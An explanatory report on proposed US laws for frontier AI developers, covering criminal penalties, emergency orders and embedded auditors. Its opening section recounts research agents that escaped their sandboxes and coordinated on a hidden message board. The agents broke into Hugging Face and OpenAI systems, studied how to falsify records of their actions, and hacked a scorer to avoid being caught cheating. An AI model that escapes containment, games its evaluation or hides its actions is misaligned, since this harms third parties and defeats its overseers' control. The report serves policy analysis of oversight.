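# Criminal liability and embedded government auditors in frontier AI regulation

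## Frontier AI oversight today and the two proposed additions

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, carry out research tasks and operate other programs with little human help. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power used to train their models, by revenue or spending, or by some mix of these.

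Two proposals for regulating frontier AI developers gained support in 2026. One would make some of the developers' conduct a crime. The other would place embedded auditors in their companies. These are outsiders who work inside a company on an ongoing basis, check its safety practices and can report to government. An embedded auditor may be a government supervisor, who is a public employee with legal powers to demand information, or an embedded evaluator, who works for a private organisation under a contract or licence. Neither proposal has a track record in AI law, and much of the support for both came from a single incident in July 2026.

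### Oversight before release

Developers already test their models before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual cycle: testers give a model questions or scenarios, the company fixes the problems they find, the testers try again, and the company decides whether to release the model. Critics object that much can happen before that decision. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research well before any customer sees it, a practice called internal deployment. Its researchers may also deliberately turn off the model's safeguards, because they learn little from testing for dangerous skills if the model refuses to show them. A rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

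Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If she is right, oversight will also be harder the later it begins.

### The Hugging Face incident

In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described events that began inside the company and ended two months later in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In May, OpenAI was training new research models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and many of the sandboxes had no internet access. Some agents could not finish their tasks because a file they needed was missing. They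 began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had provided for installing software, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.

More signs came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents in that test gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand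 the traffic between agents.

By 8 July agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They then targeted OpenAI's research network and had administrator access to a cluster of machines there by 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

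Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system. The company could not tell which model had powered it and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the source. It identified its models' involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and published a first account on 21 July. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Rules that apply only to released models would not have covered that prototype, which did most of the damage.

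Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI. They spent six days on the premises, and the terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response from the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions.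 In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined, an agent had successfully faked some output, though every case was small. The team had to use AI agents for much of the reading and describes them as often unreliable, so the more detailed figures deserve some caution.

Wijk and colleagues, outside investigators with access to the transcripts, filled a gap in OpenAI's first account of why the models broke in. OpenAI published that account two days after the alarm, when gaps were to be expected, and said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the expected answers by a shortcut, and were trying to avoid being disqualified by the scorer for cheating. OpenAI had never built a check for cheating into its version of the test, so the break-in could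 gain them nothing. In its August account, the company accepts much of this but still names the search for solutions as a primary driver.

Other companies then checked their own records. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found three unnoticed intrusions from test environments its staff had wrongly believed were sealed, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. METR had already documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder. It is hard for outsiders to know the true number. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported 27 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure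 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

### The law in force

The oldest American frontier law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Tam writes in *United States*, a review of the new rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie, that the act mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. It also gives the state some information about what happens inside the company, because developers must submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are civil and capped at 1 million dollars per violation.

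New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Its penalties are also civil, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028. Tam's account of these state laws describes publication, reporting and audit duties but no new crime.

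The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 20 billion dollars in turnover, the ceiling would be 600 million dollars. These fines are administrative, so a regulator can impose them without a criminal conviction. The Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but, as NPR notes, does not require it.

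The reporting duties seem to fit an event like the one in July poorly. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which concluded that arguably none of the new state laws required a report of the Hugging Face incident. SB 53, for example, treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and the July break-in injured nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, which leaves some room to argue that the incident was reportable.

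State attorneys general have therefore relied on older, more general laws. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer-protection statutes. California sued on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, and sought civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations in other ways. California also requested an injunction, which could matter far more to the company than the penalties.

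The US government has so far relied on promises from frontier AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have internal and external auditors assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls self-policing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. A company that misses the deadline would break its pledge but face no legal penalty under the accord.

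Congress may go further. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and by early December lawmakers were considering three substantial frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. AP found no consensus yet on which of the bills' ideas could pass.

### Crimes, civil wrongs and companies

In a civil case, a victim sues for damages or a public authority asks a court for a penalty or an order, and the claimant usually has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. Criminal law lets the state punish, but the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The sentence can be a fine, a period of court supervision or, for an individual, prison. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, argues that a conviction also condemns, which damages cannot do, and that it can support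 orders to withdraw a model or rebuild a compliance programme. The second point is weaker, because civil courts can also issue orders. California is now asking one for orders against OpenAI.

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or mens rea, which the law divides into grades. A person acts with intent if they aim at the result, and with knowledge if they are aware that it will follow. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Criminal negligence is a gross failure to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. Some regulatory offences carry strict liability, meaning they require no guilty mind. Slabe points out that the US Supreme Court has largely limited these to minor matters with modest penalties.

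A company has no mind, so the law attributes a person's state of mind to it. American federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit, a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). English law also requires a human offender, but it is narrower because that person must be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority.

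The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face's systems in the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecutor alleging recklessness would focus on the weeks before the incident, especially the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the run continue. The defence would answer that the leaders who restarted testing in July had never heard of the message board. A recklessness case would also need an offence that covers this conduct, and in Slabe's view no existing one squarely fits.

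Legislators can fill the gap in two ways. They can give developers clear duties and make it a crime to defy those duties. The guilty mind is then fairly easy to prove, since a company that has received an order knows about it. Or they can base the crime on the harm caused. Slabe favours a failure-to-prevent offence, under which a company is guilty if its AI system causes serious harm and it cannot show that it took reasonable precautions. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called more loosely for "liability or criminal sanction" for companies whose AI does illegal things, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*.

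### Evaluation, audit and supervision

Evaluation, audit and continuous supervision are different jobs, though people in the field use the terms loosely. An evaluation tests a model, for instance to see how well it can hack or whether it lies. An audit checks whether a company has done what its safety framework or the law requires. In continuous supervision, the supervisor stays with no end date, sees decisions as staff make them, and can ask questions before anything has gone wrong.

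ExploitGym was itself an evaluation, but it measured the models' skill, and the danger came from the set-up around them. A yearly audit could have examined how OpenAI isolated its agents and who received security alerts, but an audit in March would not have covered what happened in June. An on-site supervisor could have asked about the 27 June alert that same week. The supervisor might not have recognized its importance, though, since OpenAI's own responders saw the message board and let the run continue.

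Outside evaluators currently work under tight limits. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard in the field. In mid-September Anthropic announced the first embedded arrangement, which will give staff of the consulting firm Accenture access much like an employee's.

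The table sets out the main positions on what to add. The first four can be combined. The FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July, for example, would license private organisations to assess developers and would also allow criminal penalties for defying a suspension order, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| Position | What it would add | Example |
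|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for disobedience | Punishment for defying an order, building a banned system or deceiving a regulator | The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for defying a suspension order |
| Criminal penalties for harm | Punishment when an AI system causes serious harm that the developer failed to prevent | Slabe's proposed offence |
| Government supervisors | Public employees inside the company, with legal powers to demand information | The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three bills |
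| Embedded evaluators | Private staff inside the company, under contract or licence | Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture |
| Neither | Voluntary commitments, civil lawsuits or other regulation | President Trump's preference for self-policing |

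## Prison for building banned systems, defying orders or deceiving regulators

Some supporters of criminal penalties would punish a developer for building a banned system, defying a government order or lying to a regulator, even before anyone has been hurt. The law already punishes drunk drivers who reach home safely. These supporters want to punish steps that could lead to a catastrophe because a trial is of little use after one that kills thousands of people or can't be reversed. Slabe's proposed offence, by contrast, requires serious harm.

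The idea predates 2026. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan commissioned by the US State Department. It recommended that Congress outlaw training above a set amount of computing power and require government permission for models somewhat below that level. It also raised prison as a possible punishment for publishing the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of powerful models. A month later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, released a model bill that combined permits for the most capable systems, emergency powers to halt dangerous ones, and criminal penalties. Neither proposal became law, but much of their design reappeared in a September 2026 bill that adds an outright ban.

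### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

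Sanders and Casar narrowed the first definition in the three weeks after they announced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. The later summary, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. A model that only matched people at many kinds of work would have met the first definition but may not meet the second.

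The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the pause would cover models that the state law does not. According to Stan, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president or Congress could therefore prolong it by leaving the department short of staff. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, a kind of licence, from the department.

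The new cabinet department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that it could inspect powerful models before release and order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Developers already use their models for coding and research under human direction, so how much current work this would stop depends on how the department defines recursive self-improvement.

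Under the sponsors' summary, "persons" who violate the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide describes a narrower group, limited to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. By that account, a junior engineer at OpenAI would probably not face prison, but the executive who approved the training run could, as could a programmer working alone.

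Recklessness is a fairly low standard for a 20-year sentence. A prosecutor would have to show that the executive saw a serious risk of building a superintelligence and went ahead, but not that the executive wanted or expected to build one. Some executives have publicly warned about where their own technology may lead, which would make it easier to prove that they saw the risk.

For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide, describing the bill as introduced, mentions loss of authorisation to operate and forfeiture of the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. If the authorisation covers only AI, a company such as Google could lose it and still run its search and advertising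 business, but dissolution would end that business too.

Sanders and Casar present the ban partly as a way to hold the companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would halt development if they could not keep a system safe, and a similar 2023 commitment by Anthropic. The sponsors think none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in and the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. A company could not withdraw or reinterpret a criminal statute as it can its own promise.

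Some people inside the companies agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two who signed statements of support, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These statements don't show how common that view is among their colleagues.

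The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and was still in committee in early November. Its sponsors had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers, which they have since done. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which begins in January. If it passed, President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto it.

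The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The offences are similar in form, since the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without authority, even if nobody ever uses the weapon. The sentences are less similar. The minimum for that crime is 25 years, and the 20-year figure matches a different federal offence, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act also requires knowledge, while the AI bill would apparently require only recklessness. People who build an atomic weapon know what they are building, but it is much less clear that people who build a superintelligence would.

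### Whether an engineer could know in advance

The main objection to the ban is that it is too vague to send anyone to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause had forced judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court was less troubled by laws that apply a loose standard, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. The ban might survive because a court would be judging a real model, but it could still be a poor guide for the people who have to obey it.

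Whether OpenAI's Astra exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains depends on which humans it is compared with and what counts as a domain. It plausibly already outperforms an average adult in most domains, since an average adult cannot write complex software, prove a new theorem and summarise a medical paper in several languages. It would outperform leading specialists in some fields but not in others. Astra does well if the domains are university subjects, but the result may differ if they are things people do at work, such as running a team for a year or calming an angry customer. The sponsors' summaries don't specify which humans or which domains to use.

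The second definition is also hard to apply because no safe experiment could show whether a model is able to disempower humanity. The Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had told the agents to attempt, fell far short of that. Developers would have to infer whether a model has this ability from narrower tests, and experts would disagree about the inference.

Engineers can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts. The resulting model's abilities are much harder to predict, and developers discover most of them by testing the trained model. Those abilities can also grow later through further training or better software tools, so a model could be lawful when its training ends and illegal a few months later, after someone connects it to new tools.

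So an engineer planning a successor to Astra could not tell with any confidence, from the definition alone, whether training it would be a crime. The recklessness requirement gives some protection, because someone who honestly saw no serious risk of crossing the line would be innocent. But it gives the most protection to people who think least about the danger, since a careful memo about it would be evidence against the person who wrote it.

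Supporters can reply that the ban would operate alongside clearer rules. During the pause, the definition would hardly matter, because any training run of 10^25 operations would be forbidden, and an engineer can calculate that number. After the pause, a company would need a charter, and it would know whether it had one. Similarly, "safe driver" is difficult to define, but driving without a licence is a clear offence because an examiner has already judged who is fit to drive. Under the bill, the department would make that kind of judgement about a model before a company took the legal risk.

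This reply is good for most cases but leaves two gaps. First, a chartered company might train a model that is far more capable than anyone expected. The charter removes the doubt only if it protects a company that kept to its terms, and Sanders and Casar mention no such protection in their summary. Second, training methods might improve until someone can build a superintelligence with fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer below that threshold would need no charter and would have only the definition to go by.

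### Defying an emergency order

An order to one company about one model leaves less doubt. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, creates emergency orders of this kind and makes it a crime to defy one. A prosecutor would not have to prove anything about how intelligent the model was.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to development and internal use as well as release, so it could have covered the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to publish. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single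 incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. Only the risk has to exist now or soon, so the Secretary could arguably act against a model that is dangerous today even if any harm were years away.

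The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer must get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. It lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts.

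The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so at this stage the department reviews its own order.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order requires the full finding in writing, with the facts and reasons behind it. If a developer waits until day ten to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer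 meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

Courts have little role in the early stages. The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. Apart from constitutional challenges to the law itself, no court may review a provisional order until a final order exists. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for 45 days without court review of the order. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether it had been lawful. The bill offers developers some protection in return. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office notes that section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, and the bill's text applies that limit to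 the president as well.

A developer that defies a provisional or final order faces a civil penalty of up to 10 million dollars per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost 450 million dollars. After 60 days, the total could reach 600 million dollars, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for a company with 20 billion dollars in turnover.

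The criminal penalty applies to a person who wilfully violates an order or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation. The maximum is 10 years in prison, a fine of $1 million per violation, or both. For a large company, the criminal fine would matter little compared with the civil one, especially since each day counts separately only for the civil penalty. The clause matters mainly because it puts individuals at risk of prison, including an executive who directs a violation without working on the model.

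"Wilfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. That is harder to prove than the recklessness in the Sanders and Casar bill, but a specific order makes it easier to prove, because an engineer who has read the order knows what to stop doing. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires each order to name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous practice "with reasonable particularity", and set out the restrictions and a timeline for compliance.

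An order suspending a model also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and an engineer could reasonably wonder whether a tenth of the training data is a substantial part. A person who made an honest mistake about this would not have acted wilfully, and a cautious company could ask the Commerce Department first.

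A more serious worry is that an executive could go to prison for defying an order that the Secretary should never have issued. The bill bars anyone from challenging the validity of a final order in an enforcement case, which seems to include a criminal trial. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because the defendants had been able to challenge the controls in a separate court. Developers could challenge a final order that way, but not a provisional one, at least at first, so the case for making it a crime to defy a provisional order is weaker.

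The government can only issue an order about a danger it knows of. OpenAI did not identify its own models as the intruders at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and the Commerce Department could hardly have known sooner. The FRONTIER Act is meant to give the government more information through incident reports, yearly audits and licensed private verifiers, all of which depend on developers telling the truth. The verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

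### Lying to a regulator

A crime of deception is the easiest of these offences to defend against the charge of vagueness, because people who knowingly lie do not need an expert to tell them they are lying. Yet the FRONTIER Act punishes lying less severely than disobedience. The largest developers it covers must report to the Commerce Department after each outside assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the section that sets this penalty includes no prison term.

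An older federal law fills part of the gap. It sets a prison term of up to five years for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency, and it would cover these reports without any new AI offence. It is less certain whether the law covers a lie told to a private verifier. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the lie concerned a matter within the agency's authority, for example because the verifier was going to pass the information on to the agency.

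SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models certify to a new state office that they were following the bill's safety rules. In early versions, a senior officer had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, which in California can bring up to four years in prison. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an officer who had assessed a model honestly and got it wrong would have committed no crime.

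That distinction got lost in the argument over the bill. Opponents in the technology industry warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. Wiener denied this in a public letter to two leading critics, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2024 he nonetheless removed the perjury clause and relied on civil penalties instead. His office maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties were enough to deter lying to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month, largely because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. The clause Wiener dropped was much milder than the criminal penalties in the 2026 bills.

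California's current case against OpenAI gives an idea of how such a clause might work. The state alleges that the company publicly reported far fewer losses of control than it admitted to investigators. If an officer had certified the lower figure to the state under penalty of perjury, prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew it was false when signing. The officer could answer that the company had counted only the serious incidents, or that staff had found the others later. Prosecutors would then need internal records or witnesses to show otherwise.

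## Criminal liability for harm that a developer failed to prevent

Nobody had ordered OpenAI to shut down its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law against defying orders would not have covered the break-in. Other supporters of criminal penalties want courts to be able to convict a developer when its system does serious damage that reasonable care would have prevented, whether or not a regulator foresaw the danger.

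Employers already face this kind of liability in some countries. In several Australian states, prosecutors can charge a firm with a form of manslaughter if a roofer falls to his death because the firm gave him no harness. Slabe, who led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser in Australia, notes that company officers faced up to 25 years in prison if negligence caused a death.

### Why a hacking charge would probably fail today

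*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like an indictment and a confession. A human employee who broke in would have meant to do it, and a federal court could treat that person's guilt as the company's. But an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind, so it has no guilt that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

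A prosecutor could instead try to charge the company for its own conduct under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but would have to prove intent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed thousands of them. He said he had never meant to do damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the statute did not require intent to cause damage. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's staff intended such unauthorized access.

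Justice Department policy similarly requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the statute in its present form for these incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after the third or fourth incident a developer knows what its agents can do.

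Kajunju is right that developers have had fair warning, but that proves less than the hacking statute requires. A delivery company knows that some of its drivers will speed this year without knowing that a particular driver is speeding this afternoon. Such general knowledge supports a charge of recklessness. But the statute requires the break-in itself to be intentional, and recklessness matters only for the damage that follows.

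The gap is narrower when somebody dies, because ordinary homicide law covers reckless killing by almost any means. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* goes through several cases that show how much depends on the warnings a defendant received:

- Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto. They argued that executives had known about a flaw in the fuel tank and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted the company.
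- After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.
- Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour in a San Francisco apartment building, after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder.

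Knoller had seen the danger herself many times. If an agent killed someone, a prosecutor would want to show that the developer had also seen the danger repeatedly, and California's untested figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI would be obvious evidence to consider. But the agents in July damaged only computer systems, and a prosecutor who cannot prove intent has few criminal charges to bring for that kind of harm.

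### Treating the AI as an employee

Under respondeat superior, a company answers for its employees' acts. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes extending this rule to AI systems. In Slabe's summary, a system's conduct would count as a firm's own when the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does. A court would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. One wrongful refusal by a bank's lending system looks like a mistake, but if the system refuses thousands of customers from the same ethnic group and the bank keeps it running after they complain, a court could reasonably conclude that the bank meant to discriminate.

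This approach is attractive because existing crimes would then apply to AI systems without Congress having to write new ones. Slabe calls it an elegant repair but has two main worries. First, the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one of the same break-in. Second, a pattern may be hard to prove because investigating how a frontier model behaves is complex and expensive.

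The second worry is more serious for catastrophes than for everyday wrongs. A court can compare the thousands of decisions that a lending system makes, but a model that helps cause a single disaster may leave no pattern. Supporters of criminal penalties care most about such disasters.

### Extending the hacking statute

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill would keep the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but lower the mental state that a prosecutor must prove when an AI agent does the hacking. According to MeriTalk, the bill would set separate rules for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it.

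An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Read literally, this makes no sense, because an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. Hawley's own account is clearer. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which he said that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which means the user is the one who must be reckless.

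A developer would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, for failing to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Hawley described a narrower standard, with charges against companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, under which a company could be guilty even if it didn't know its agent could hack. The two standards will often lead to the same result for frontier developers, since they routinely test how well their models can hack. A start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model might have run no such test, so its guilt could depend on whether the law covers companies that only had reason to know.

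The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block hacking by operators and developers. Hawley has said that the bill would raise criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that it would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". LaCasse wrote on 2 October, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that the senators had announced plans to introduce the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before January, they will have to start again in the new Congress.

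The rule for operators would affect far more companies than the rule for developers, because any business that gives an agent its passwords and a task is an operator. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one major provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine who pays for the damage but not who is guilty of a crime, so a developer that failed to build reasonable safeguards could still be prosecuted.

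Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help much, because hacking law is supposed to treat all technologies alike. Congress could address that concern by applying the rule to any software that chooses its own targets, including self-spreading programs like Morris's as well as AI agents.

### A failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe proposes a new crime with a structure taken from British law. In 2010 the UK made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people acting for it, and it later added similar offences for tax evasion and fraud. The fraud offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, came into force in September 2025. It applies to large organisations, broadly those with two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

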